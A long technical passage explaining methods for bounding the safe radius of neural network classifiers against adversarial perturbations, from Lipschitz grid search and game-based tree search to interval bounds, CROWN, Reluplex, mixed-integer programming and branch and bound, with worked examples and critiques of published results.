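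The value minus this lower bound is a valid error bound, but it is known only after the search. It may be large because many correctly classified grid points can have margins too small to pass. As τ shrinks, the required margin falls towards zero, and the lower bound approaches the true radius.

Part of the original claim about the value still holds. If a wrong class leads the original class by more than K · h at some adversarial example, it also leads at the nearest grid point, so the network misclassifies that point too. An untargeted game with value v therefore shows that no adversarial example with a lead above K · h is closer than v − h. With a step of 0.05, the search missed the dip because class B never leads there by more than 0.12, while K · h is 0.3.

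Even this requirement is demanding for images. No lead can exceed 1, so on MNIST in L2 with a step of 0.01, the statement excludes nothing unless K is below about 7.

### The number of grid points

The lower bound, r − h, is useful only if it exceeds margin / K, the radius proved by a single evaluation at the original image. The original image has to pass the grid test, so margin / K is larger than h. The lower bound can therefore exceed margin / K only if r is greater than 2h, the full diagonal of a cell.

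Every image in which each dimension has moved by at most one step lies within that diagonal, whether the distance is L1, L2 or L∞. If each dimension can move both ways, there are 3ⁿ such images, or about 10³⁷⁴ for MNIST, and all of them have to pass. Many MNIST pixels are black and can only become brighter, which reduces the count, but even if every pixel could move in only one direction, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

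Restricting changes to one feature of a photograph still leaves too many images to check exhaustively. If each pixel in a 100-pixel feature can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible images. Ten input dimensions give 59,049 combinations and five give 243, so exhaustive checking is realistic for a controller that reads a few sensors.

The required step is also very small. If K is 10 and the smallest margin in the region is 0.5, the step for MNIST in L2 has to be below 0.5 / (14 × 10), or about 0.0036, which is less than one grey level (0.0039).

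These numbers get worse if K is an overestimate. A K twice as large as necessary halves the step, which multiplies the number of grid points in a region by roughly 2ⁿ, another factor of 10²³⁶ for MNIST. Wu and colleagues write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, but the step is inversely proportional to the constant, and the number of points increases with it.

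### How tightly one can bound a Lipschitz constant

A network's smallest valid Lipschitz constant in L2 is its steepest slope anywhere. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020) proves, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method can even approximate it within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of input dimensions. This is a worst-case result, so a method may do much better on a particular network.

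The product of layer norms is a loose bound when consecutive layers stretch different directions most. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies input 1 by 10 and leaves input 2 unchanged, while the second leaves input 1 unchanged and multiplies input 2 by 10. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product is 100. But together the layers multiply each input by 10, so the true Lipschitz constant is 10. With many layers, these overestimates can multiply.

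The review groups the available methods into six families, which differ in whether their answers are safe to use in a proof:

- Power iteration estimates the norm of a single layer by repeatedly applying its weight matrix to a vector. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small unless one adds an allowance for the error.
- Extreme value theory uses slopes at sampled inputs to estimate the largest slope. It can miss a steep region, so its answer is not a proven bound.
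- Derivative bound propagation carries bounds on the slopes through the network layer by layer.
- Spectral alignment takes account of how far the most-stretched directions of successive layers agree, which is what the product of norms ignores.
- Convex relaxations replace the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is never too small.
- Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU's on or off state explicitly. It can give the exact constant, but may take far too long on a large network.

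LipSDP is a convex relaxation that uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. It searches for the smallest Lipschitz constant that these limits allow, considering all the layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports that this gives tighter estimates than the product of norms. The paper uses a restricted form of LipSDP, in which one of the matrices is diagonal, because there are counterexamples to the version with a full matrix. The restriction matters because a constant that is even slightly too small can invalidate a safety proof.

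Another option is to design the network so that its constant is easier to bound. *Incremental stability in p = 1 and p = ∞* (2026) uses activation functions whose slope, measured as a norm, is 1 almost everywhere. The activation functions then add no slack to the bound, which depends only on the weight matrices. This doesn't help verify an existing network with ordinary activation functions.

The importance of a tight constant depends on the network and the distance measure. In *LEVIS*, the crude constant understated the safe radius by a factor of about two in L2 but almost ten in L1. Even a factor of two is too much error for the repaired grid bound to be useful.

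A local constant only has to hold near one input, so it can be much smaller than a global one. Without the dip, the second one-number network is flat between 0 and 0.45. Its local constant there is 0, so one evaluation at 0.2 proves a radius of 0.25, compared with 0.05 from the global constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* gives a mixed-integer formulation for such constants. Using it at every grid point would mean solving a hard optimisation problem at each one, and it may be simpler to run an exact verifier on the whole region.

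Wu and colleagues chose the grid step themselves in their experiments instead of computing a Lipschitz constant K, so their reported lower bounds are proofs only if that step satisfies a condition that nobody has checked. For the handwritten 4, the lower bound was 0.012. If the margin was close to 1, evaluating the network once on the original image would prove the same radius for any K up to about 83, without a grid or a game.

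## Computing upper and lower bounds: tree search, A* and alpha-beta pruning

Backward induction would give the exact value of either game, but it has to visit every image within the budget. Wu and colleagues instead use three algorithms that search part of the game and bound its value. Monte Carlo tree search produces upper bounds in both games. A* produces lower bounds in the cooperative game, and alpha-beta pruning produces them in the competitive game. All of these bounds are for images on the grid. A lower bound has implications for the images between grid points only if the margins at the grid points are large enough relative to the grid step.

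An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. If each pixel's value can move up or down, 2n = 1,568 images are one step away from the original. About 1.2 million images (2n²) are two steps away, consisting of 2n in which one pixel has moved twice and 2n(n − 1) in which two pixels have each moved once. About 643 million are three steps away.

A search tree is larger still, because it has a separate node for each order in which the same moves can be made. Wu and colleagues estimate roughly 1000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) nodes for small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for ImageNet photographs.

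### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search stores a small part of the tree and explores the rest by playing games out at random. Each stored node records how many playouts have passed through it, the sum of the distances at which they ended, and the best image found below it. One round has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the original image, the program picks one child at each node until it reaches a node without children.
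2. Expansion: it adds a child for every move available there.
3. Simulation: from each new child, both players move at random until the play ends.
4. Backpropagation: the program passes the final image and its distance back up to the original image, updating every node on the way.

For the selection step, Wu and colleagues give each child the weight

d / (average distance of its playouts) + √(2 ln N / m),

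where d is the budget, N is the parent's number of playouts and m is the child's. The first term favours moves whose playouts end close to the original. The second favours moves that the program has rarely tried.

In the four-pixel example, the features are the two rows, the distance is L1 and the budget is 0.6. In the first round, the program adds both features as children. Suppose the playout from the top row finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, while the one from the bottom row exceeds the budget, at distance 0.7. The upper bound is now 0.5, and the weights are 0.6 / 0.5 + 1.18 = 2.38 for the top row and 0.6 / 0.7 + 1.18 = 2.03 for the bottom row.

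In the second round the program picks the top row with probability 2.38 / (2.38 + 2.03), or 54%. It adds Player II's four moves there and plays each one out. If these playouts end at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the upper bound falls to 0.3, which is the value of the game.

The average distance for the top row has meanwhile risen from 0.5 to 0.54, which lowers the first term of its weight from 1.2 to 1.11. The program has just found the nearest adversarial example there, but one good playout among many poor ones has little influence on the average.

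The usual version of tree search always follows the child with the largest weight, but Wu and colleagues choose at random in proportion to the weights. This makes the search much less focused. After many playouts the second term is close to zero, so a child whose playouts end at half the distance of another's gets only twice as many visits. If Player II had 200 moves and one was twice as good as each of the others, the program would try that move about 1% of the time and each of the others about 0.5%.

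Random playouts are also poor at finding close adversarial examples in large images. For a linear classifier that gives all n pixels the same weight, the best L2 attack moves every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. Random moves go the wrong way half the time and mostly cancel out, so at the same distance they typically change the margin by only 1/√n as much, which is 1/28 for MNIST.

The program stops when time runs out or when the bound has not improved for a chosen number of rounds. Neither condition shows that the bound is close to the value. If each round has a 1% chance of improving the bound, 100 rounds will still pass without improvement 37% of the time.

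Wu and colleagues claim that the upper bound in the cooperative game never gets worse, but their update rule doesn't quite ensure this. It sets a node's best image to the best among its children, so when the program expands a node, it can lose an adversarial example found in that node's own first playout. Keeping the nearest adversarial example from all playouts fixes this.

### When a random playout gives an upper bound

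In the cooperative game, any adversarial example gives an upper bound, however the program found it. But in the competitive game, a random playout may use features that a hostile Player I would never pick. For example, suppose the program is searching the four-pixel image, whose competitive value is 0.5. It has added the two rows as children and plays each out once. From the top row, the players happen to brighten pixel 1, pixel 3 and pixel 1 again. From the bottom row, they brighten pixel 3 and then pixel 1 twice. Both playouts reach an adversarial example at 0.3. Player I takes the larger result, also 0.3, so the program reports 0.3 as an upper bound even though the true value is 0.5.

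Wu and colleagues state as a lemma that the result is also an upper bound in the competitive game, and refer to the proof for the cooperative game. That proof relies on every playout giving an upper bound, which is no longer true when Player I moves at random. In this example, the reported number would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.5 as the tree grows. Huang and colleagues call a pair of bounds an "anytime approximate guarantee" only if a mathematical proof supports them, and the upper bound here has none.

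The bound becomes valid if each playout stays within one feature and the program reports the largest distance found, as Wu and colleagues describe for their experiments.

A second problem is that the selection weights favour short distances at every node, including those where Player I wants a long one. This preference would have suited both players in the earlier game of Wicker and colleagues, where Player I always wanted a nearby adversarial example. In the competitive game, it makes the search spend too long on moves that Player I would not choose. For example, if the playouts end at an average distance of 0.4 in the top row and 0.6 in the bottom row, the first terms of the weights are 1.5 and 1. The program eventually spends about 60% of its rounds on the top row, although Player I will choose the bottom one. This wastes time but does not make a bound false. Using the average distance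 divided by d at Player I's nodes would correct it.

### A* and why its heuristic never overestimates

A* keeps a list of images that it has reached but not yet expanded. For each image, it sums the distance from the original and an estimate, called the heuristic, of the remaining distance to an adversarial example. It then expands the image with the smallest total by adding its neighbours to the list, and repeats. The search ends when the image with the smallest total is an adversarial example.

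For this to find the nearest adversarial example, the heuristic must never be larger than the true remaining distance. Such a heuristic is called admissible. Wu and colleagues use

margin / K,

where K is again the largest sum of the Lipschitz constants of the image's class and a rival class. The margin shrinks by at most K per unit of distance, so no adversarial example can be closer than this.

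In the four-pixel image, K is 0.8 for L1. The list contains these images, among others:

| Image | Distance so far | Margin | Heuristic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 0.18 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| pixel 1 up | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| pixel 1 up twice | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| pixel 2 or pixel 3 up | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| pixel 1 up, and pixel 2 or 3 up | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
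| pixel 1 up twice, and pixel 2 or 3 up | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.3 |
| pixel 4 up or down | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.225 | 0.325 |

A* expands 7 of the 1,281 images within the budget, namely those in the first five rows (the fourth and fifth rows stand for two images each). The smallest remaining total is then 0.3, which belongs to an adversarial example, so the search stops with the correct value.

The saving depends on a tight K. If K were ten times too large, every heuristic value would shrink to a tenth, and the total would be little more than the distance so far. A* would then expand all 41 images within two steps before accepting the adversarial example at 0.3. With a very loose constant on MNIST, A* has to go through the 1.2 million images two steps away before it can complete the third step.

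In L1, the smallest total on the list is always a lower bound on the value, provided no move undoes an earlier one. Here it is 0.225 at the start. L1 distances on this grid are multiples of 0.1, so a single evaluation of the network proves that the value is at least 0.3. Instead of using this bound, Wu and colleagues report the distance of the deepest level the search has completed.

The published algorithm's formula for the heuristic uses the margin of whichever class the network assigns to the image, so the heuristic is positive even for an adversarial example, where no distance remains. It has to be zero there, as in the table. The search also needs a depth limit or a check for repeated images, because otherwise A* would never finish. From "pixel 1 up", Player II can darken pixel 1 again, which produces a new copy of the original with a total of 0.225. Expanding that copy leads to another,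 and there will always be a copy on the list with a total below 0.3.

### Equal depth does not mean equal distance

Wu and colleagues use a depth limit. Their program explores all plays of one move, then all plays of two moves, and so on. If it completes a level without finding an adversarial example, it reports that level's distance from the original image as the lower bound. They justify this by saying that all nodes at the same depth are equally far from the original image, but this is true only for the L1 distance and only if no move undoes an earlier one.

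In L2, four steps in the same pixel give a distance of 4τ, while four steps in four different pixels give 2τ. In L∞, the distances are 4τ and τ. If the players may undo moves, the distance after four steps can be zero.

After a search completes four levels in L2, the nearest unchecked image has five pixels changed by one step each. The proven lower bound is therefore √5 · τ, or about 2.24τ, not 4τ. In L∞ the depth limit is almost useless for MNIST. Moving all 784 pixels by one step takes 784 moves but gives a distance of only τ, so completing a few levels proves only that every changed image is at least τ away.

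The search can also return an adversarial example that isn't the closest in L2. Suppose an image with four pixels has exactly two adversarial examples on the grid. In one, all four pixels are one step brighter, which takes four moves and gives a distance of 2τ. In the other, pixel 1 is two steps darker and pixel 2 is one step darker, which takes three moves and gives a distance of 2.24τ. The depth-limited search reaches the second example first and returns 2.24τ as the exact minimum distance, although the true minimum is 2τ.

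Removing the depth limit does not help, because the sum of the distance so far and the heuristic is also misleading. Suppose the heuristic always equals the exact L2 distance to the nearer of the two examples. After one pixel has become brighter, the distance so far is τ and the remaining distance to the first example is √3 · τ, for a total of 2.73τ. The total never exceeds 2.41τ on the best route to the second example, so A* finishes that route first.

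The heuristic itself is still admissible. The error lies in adding two L2 distances, since the straight line from the original to an adversarial example is usually shorter than the route through an image in between. A valid total for L2 is

√(distance so far² + heuristic²),

if the search only allows moves that take a pixel further from its original value. In L∞ the larger of the two numbers is valid. With the corrected total, the route to the first example never exceeds 2τ, so A* accepts that example before the one at 2.24τ. The counterexample and the correction both follow from the definitions in the paper, and neither appears in it.

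### Alpha-beta pruning

In a competitive game, a program can often skip part of the tree because one player would never let the play go there. Alpha-beta pruning tracks alpha, the largest payoff that Player I can already secure, and beta, the smallest that Player II can already secure. Once alpha is at least as large as beta, the program can skip the rest of the current branch.

In the game where Player II can choose a payoff of 1 or 6 after "left" and 3 or 4 after "right", the program starts with "right", finds that Player II will choose 3, and sets alpha to 3. It then tries "left", where the first reply gives 1, so Player II can hold Player I to 1 there. Player I will prefer "right" whatever the other reply gives, so the program skips the other reply, 6.

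In the competitive game with one choice of feature, this saves work whenever a feature turns out to be more fragile than one the program has already examined. Suppose the program starts with the bottom row of the four-pixel image. It checks the 41 images in that row that are closer than 0.5, finds them all correctly classified, and then finds the adversarial example at 0.5, which sets alpha to 0.5. In the top row, brightening pixel 1 three times gives an adversarial example at 0.3. The program can then drop the row without checking whether it contains a closer example. If it had started with the top row, it would have had to find the exact distance there as well.

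A lower bound on the competitive value requires a proof for only one feature. If no change of less than 0.4 to the bottom row causes misclassification, Player I can guarantee a distance of at least 0.4 by picking that row, however fragile the other row is. An upper bound requires an adversarial example in every feature.

The pseudocode published by Wu and colleagues computes complete minima and maxima. The test that cuts a branch short appears only in the text. Their program also stops at a depth limit and then uses the distance of the current image as the payoff. If Player II may undo moves, the best play up to a depth of two is to brighten a pixel and darken it again, which gives a payoff of 0, a correct but useless lower bound. To get a better bound, the search has to exclude such moves and, in L2, use the smallest distance at each depth.

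### The convergence experiments

For the handwritten 4, tree search and A* produced the L2 bounds of 2.84 and 0.012, which differ by a factor of about 240. Each round of tree search took minutes. A* rounds also took minutes at first, but up to hours once the tree had grown.

Wu and colleagues also used this image to test how the number of pixels affects the bounds. They divided it into ten features by saliency and let the players change two of them at first, then more, starting with the features with the fewest pixels. They limited each run to 10 rounds of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as the number of features the players could change rose from two to ten.

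The lower bound falls so far behind because each round of A* expands only one image, and the number of images grows quickly with each step. Even if every pixel could move in only one direction, there would be 784 images one step away and 307,720 two steps away. With all ten features included, 1,000 rounds are therefore too few to check every image three steps away. Such a search can prove by exhaustion only a bound of less than two grid steps in L2, however small those steps are.

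The competitive experiments used colour images, again with ten features based on saliency. For the CIFAR-10 ship, whose upper bound in L2 fell to 1.75, Wu and colleagues give a lower bound of 0.48. However, they write in describing the accompanying figure that the lower bound for feature 4 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 over three rounds. If 0.56 is a valid lower bound for one feature, it is also one for the competitive value, so the two statements are inconsistent.

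The upper bound here is only three to four times the lower bound, which looks much better than the result for the handwritten 4. But a lower bound of 0.48 would be very hard to prove by exhaustive search on a fine grid. A feature of average size in this photograph contains about 307 of the 3,072 colour values. With a grid step of 0.24, or about 61 of the 255 colour levels, the search would have to check about 38 million images to rule out an adversarial example closer than 0.48, and many more with a finer grid. The search therefore either used a very coarse grid or left images unchecked.

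Checking a coarse grid reveals little about the images between grid points. With a step of 0.24 in 307 dimensions, an input can be up to 2.1 away from the nearest grid point in L2 distance, more than four times the bound.

The ship image also shows that the competitive value is a poor guide to an unrestricted attack. Changing a single colour value in any one of features 1, 2 and 3 was enough to cause misclassification. A colour value can change by at most 1, so the ship's safe radius is at most 1, while an attacker restricted to the most robust feature might need a change of up to 1.75.

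For a 70 speed limit sign, changing a single pixel caused misclassification in each of features 1 to 5. In feature 1, an L1 distance of 0.79 was enough. Tree search found no adversarial example in at least one other feature, and Wu and colleagues conclude that this feature is robust and that Player I wins, but a failed tree search does not prove this. A proof would require checking every grid image in the feature or using alpha-beta pruning to raise the lower bound above the budget.

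Running times in the competitive game ranged from seconds or minutes for small features to hours for large ones. With a small enough budget, the computation always finished within minutes. Such a budget is useful for checking whether a feature withstands very small changes, but if it does, the competitive value remains undetermined.

### Video

Wu and Kwiatkowska tested their version of the cooperative game, in which the players change optical flows, on a network that classifies videos of human actions. One part of the network processes single frames, taken one second apart, and another processes the sequence. A* again computes the lower bounds, but a gradient-based search replaces Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bounds. This search estimates how each change in the flow affects the network's error, then changes the flow in the direction that increases the error most.

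| Video | Upper bound (L2) | Lower bound (L2) | Rounds for each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer throw | 5,670.31 | 52.95 | 20 and 1,000 | 107 |
| floor gymnastics | 2,100.45 | 146.61 | 20 and 1,500 | 14 |

These distances add up changes over a large number of flow values, so they are much larger than those for single images. At the upper bound, the network classified the hammer throw as front crawl with 99.86% confidence.

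Instead of the heuristic used for images, Wu and Kwiatkowska use the diagonal of a grid cell, which is the same for every node. Adding a constant to every total does not change their order, so this search expands the nearest images first. The constant is also not an admissible estimate. For a single flow of 224 by 224 values, the diagonal is 224τ in L2, while an adversarial example may be only one step away. The overestimate does no harm as long as the program leaves the constant out of the bound it reports, as the published pseudocode does.

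The lower bounds are doubtful for the same reason as the one for the ship. A flow of that size has 50,176 values, so 1,000 rounds are too few to expand every image one step away. If Player II may change any value, the search rules out only adversarial examples closer than √2 · τ. A proven bound of 52.95 would then require a grid step τ of at least 37.

Computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame, and each later round took minutes. As with images, though, a round of A* could take hours once the tree had grown. On the hammer throw, the bounds converged faster when the players could change fewer flows.

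Wu and Kwiatkowska also tried a simpler change, in which each move brightens all the pixels of one frame equally. After only ten rounds, the lower bound for the hammer throw was 548.68 in L2. A short video has few such moves, so the search can go much deeper with the same effort. The bound doesn't cover changes to individual pixels, but it suggests that this kind of search is practical when there are few possible moves.

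### Text

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the tree search for text but drops the two-player game and A*. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, and the distance between two words is the distance between their lists. The safe radius of a text is the size of the smallest change to its embedded words that alters the network's answer.

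At each node of the search tree, the program picks a word to replace, so each level has one more replaced word than the level above. The program samples 1,000 replacements from the words closest to the original, then uses part-of-speech labels to filter out those that do not fit the grammar. In one example, replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the network's classification of a favourable review from positive to negative.

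La Malfa and colleagues changed the selection rule to address the weaknesses described above. Their program always follows the node with the largest weight, and it rates a node by the largest drop in confidence among its playouts, because they had found that an average over many playouts could hide an effective replacement.

La Malfa and colleagues computed the lower bounds with two existing tools, CNN-Cert and POPQORN, which enclose each layer's output between linear functions. These tools do not need a Lipschitz constant, and the group considers reliance on such constants a drawback of search-based methods. Two of its members, Wu and Kwiatkowska, had worked on the original game.

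The table gives some of their results for replacing a single word, averaged over 100 texts per collection. All embeddings here have 50 dimensions, and the distances are fractions of the largest possible distance in the embedding.

| Texts | Embedding | Words with a successful replacement | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | Keras | 6.0% | 0.055 | 0.986 |
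| AG News (news items) | GloVe | 22.4% | 0.005 | 0.898 |
| SST (short film reviews) | GloVe | 81.1% | 0.007 | 0.646 |
| NEWS (short news items) | GloVe | 96.5% | 0.001 | 0.679 |

The Keras embedding is trained together with the classifier, while GloVe is trained on which words occur near each other in a large collection of texts. The ratio between the bounds ranges from about 18 for the long reviews to several hundred for the short news items. If the search found no successful replacement for a word, La Malfa and colleagues counted that word's upper bound as 1, which raises the averages, especially for the long reviews.

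With a ten-dimensional Keras embedding, the lower bound for certain words in the IMDB reviews exceeded the largest possible distance, so no replacement of such a word can change the network's answer. Smaller embeddings generally gave higher lower bounds. On the short film reviews, the average bound fell from 0.278 with 5 dimensions to 0.002 with 100.

Part of the gap between the bounds would remain even if both methods were perfect. The tree search can only use embedding points that correspond to real words, while the lower bound has to cover every point within its radius, and most of those points are not words.

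## How exact and incomplete verifiers find the safe radius

The tools that La Malfa and colleagues used for their lower bounds do not search a grid. They work out from the network's weights what its output can be anywhere in a region, so no adversarial example can hide between grid points. The verifiers in this section do the same. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how they differ:

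a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂,

margin = 2 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b).

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2. Both x₁ and x₂ can take any value, and the distance is L∞, so the inputs within distance r form a square with both coordinates between −r and r. A margin of zero again counts as a misclassification. At (1, 0), a and b are both 1 and the margin is 0, so the safe radius is at most 1. The verifier has to find out whether any adversarial example is closer to (0, 0).

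### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a range for every number in the network. Within the square, a and b each lie between −2r and 2r, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2r. Therefore

margin ≥ 2 − 2r − 2r = 2 − 4r,

which is positive for every r below 0.5. Interval bounds certify a radius of 0.5, half the distance to the adversarial example at (1, 0).

The bound is loose because it lets both ReLUs reach 2r at once, although the first reaches 2r only at (r, r) and the second only at (r, −r).

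A crude Lipschitz constant has the same weakness. In L∞, each of the two layers has a norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives a constant of 4 and a certified radius of 2 / 4 = 0.5. The smallest valid constant for this network is 2, which would give a radius of 1, but in general that constant is hard to compute.

### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how a and b depend on the inputs. For a number z between −2r and 2r, the graph of ReLU(z) is flat up to zero and then rises to 2r. The straight line between its two ends lies above it:

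ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + r.

This line and the two pieces of the graph enclose a triangle, which is why researchers call the method the triangle relaxation. Using the line for both ReLUs gives

margin ≥ 2 − (a/2 + r) − (b/2 + r) = 2 − 2r − x₁,

because a + b = 2x₁. The second input has cancelled out, which intervals could not detect. The worst case is x₁ = r, where the bound is 2 − 3r, so the certified radius rises to 2/3, or about 0.67.

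*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which does this for networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a straight line until only the inputs remain. A ReLU that lowers the margin needs a line above its graph, and one that raises the margin needs a line below it. If the range of z does not include zero, the ReLU is always on or always off ("stable"), so replacing it causes no error. CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as tanh, and distances other than L∞. In L2, a and b range only from −1.41r to 1.41r, and the same steps certify a radius of 0.83 for the small network.

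With more layers, the errors build up. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use an example that simplifies to

p = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), q = ReLU(4x₂ − 3x₁),

f = 2p + q − 2 · ReLU(4p − 2q),

with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. Intervals put p between 0 and 7 and q between 0 and 18, so 4p − 2q lies between −36 and 28, and f is at least −56. The true minimum is −33.

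For the linear bound, the line above the last ReLU is 0.4375 · (4p − 2q) + 15.75. Substituting it gives

f ≥ −1.5p + 2.75q − 31.5.

Now p needs an upper bound, the line (7/12) · (2x₁ + x₂ + 5), and q needs a lower bound, for which zero is enough. The resulting expression has its minimum, −42, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. This removes more than half of the interval bound's error.

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the graph of a ReLU, so the lower line for q could have a slope other than 0. A slope of 1 would give a much worse bound of −66, while a slope of 0.08 gives −40.7. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes.

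All these methods are sound but incomplete. For the small network at r = 0.9, the linear lower bound is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, but a negative lower bound does not show that an adversarial example exists. The bounds can also be loose on real networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared four incomplete verifiers with exact results on small MNIST networks that had not been trained to suit those verifiers. Under the L∞ norm, the best lower bound was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

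### Four cases, and why exact answers are hard

To get an exact answer, a verifier can consider each combination of ReLUs being on or off. Within each combination, the margin is a linear function of the inputs, so its minimum is easy to find.

| a | b | Margin | Smallest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2 − 2x₁ | 2 − 2r |
| positive | negative | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 2 − 2r |
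| negative | positive | 2 − x₁ + x₂ | 2 − 2r |
| negative | negative | 2 | 2 |

The margin is therefore positive throughout the square for every r below 1, and the safe radius is exactly 1.

Two ReLUs give four cases, and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases are impossible or easy to rule out, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a neural network.

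A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network can compute this clause as

1 − ReLU(C − A − B).

The clause is violated only if A and B are false and C is true. The result is 0 in that case and 1 otherwise. We define the margin as the number of clauses minus the sum of their results, so it is zero exactly when every clause holds.

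The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. Katz and colleagues add ReLUs that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A simpler way is to add A − ReLU(2A − 1) to the margin for each input A. This term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

If the original input is 0.5 everywhere, an L∞ radius of 0.5 covers all the possible choices. The network then has an adversarial example within that radius exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An exact verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

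### Constraint solving

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, searches for an adversarial example by solving a set of equations and inequalities. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Their values may temporarily violate the ReLU function, and the algorithm corrects these violations as it runs.

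Suppose Reluplex searches the small network within a radius of 1.2. A run might start with every variable at zero (several small steps are merged here). A misclassification requires the two ReLU outputs to add up to at least 2, so the algorithm raises both to 1. They no longer match a and b, which are still 0, so it raises these to 1 as well. This requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. All constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found an adversarial example without splitting the problem into cases.

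With a radius of 0.9, x₁ = 1 is not allowed, and every repair violates another constraint. After repairing the same ReLU several times (five in the published experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is on and one where it is off. The outputs sum to at most 1.8 in every case, so there is no adversarial example within 0.9.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest were often stable, so the search covered far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

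Running time still grew quickly with the radius. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that there was no adversarial example within a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues instead hand the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y has to satisfy

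y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · s, y ≤ z − l · (1 − s).

With s = 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z and the ReLU is on. With s = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0, so y is zero and the ReLU is off. The other constraints are linear.

This formulation can minimise the distance directly, without first guessing a radius. For the small network, the optimiser finds the smallest t such that x₁ and x₂ lie between −t and t and the ReLU outputs add up to at least 2, which gives t = 1.

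The optimiser first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle again. For r = 0.9 and z = 0, choosing s = 0.5 allows an output of up to 0.9, the same limit that the line z/2 + r gives. The optimiser then fixes these variables to 0 or 1 one after another, discarding combinations that cannot improve on the best solution so far.

Narrow ranges for z make this much faster. If the search allows distances up to 2 from the start, z can lie anywhere between −4 and 4, and the relaxed ReLU can output 2 even at z = 0. In the relaxed problem, the original input then counts as an adversarial example, so the first lower bound is zero. In an experiment on MNIST, computing the ranges over all possible images instead of only those near the original raised the average time from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image.

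The number of unstable ReLUs affects verification time more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. For changes of up to 0.1 in L∞, one had an average of 121 possibly unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) likewise describe the running time of exact verification as exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

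Exact results also show how much attacks can miss. On one MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.4, the PGD attack produced an error rate of 39.2%, while the exact rate was 49.0%.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with case splits. It first computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound is negative, it runs the network on the input where the bound is lowest, to see whether this is a real adversarial example. If not, it splits the problem and bounds each part separately. For the small network at r = 0.9, linear bounds need five steps:

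| Step | Case | Lower bound on margin | Input to check | True margin there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole square | −0.7 | (0.9, 0) | 0.2 | false alarm, split on a |
| 2 | a negative | 0.2 | – | – | proved |
| 3 | a positive | −0.7 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.2 | false alarm, split on b |
| 4 | a and b positive | 0.2 | – | – | proved |
| 5 | a positive, b negative | 0.2 | – | – | proved |

In step 2, the first ReLU is off, and the bound is 2 − b/2 − r. Since b is at most 1.8, the bound is at least 0.2, so the verifier doesn't need to split on b. In step 3, the first ReLU is on, and the bound is 2 − a − b/2 − r, which is no better than before the split and improves only after the second split. For a general radius r, the bound in the three proved cases is 2 − 2r, so the same steps work for every radius below 1.

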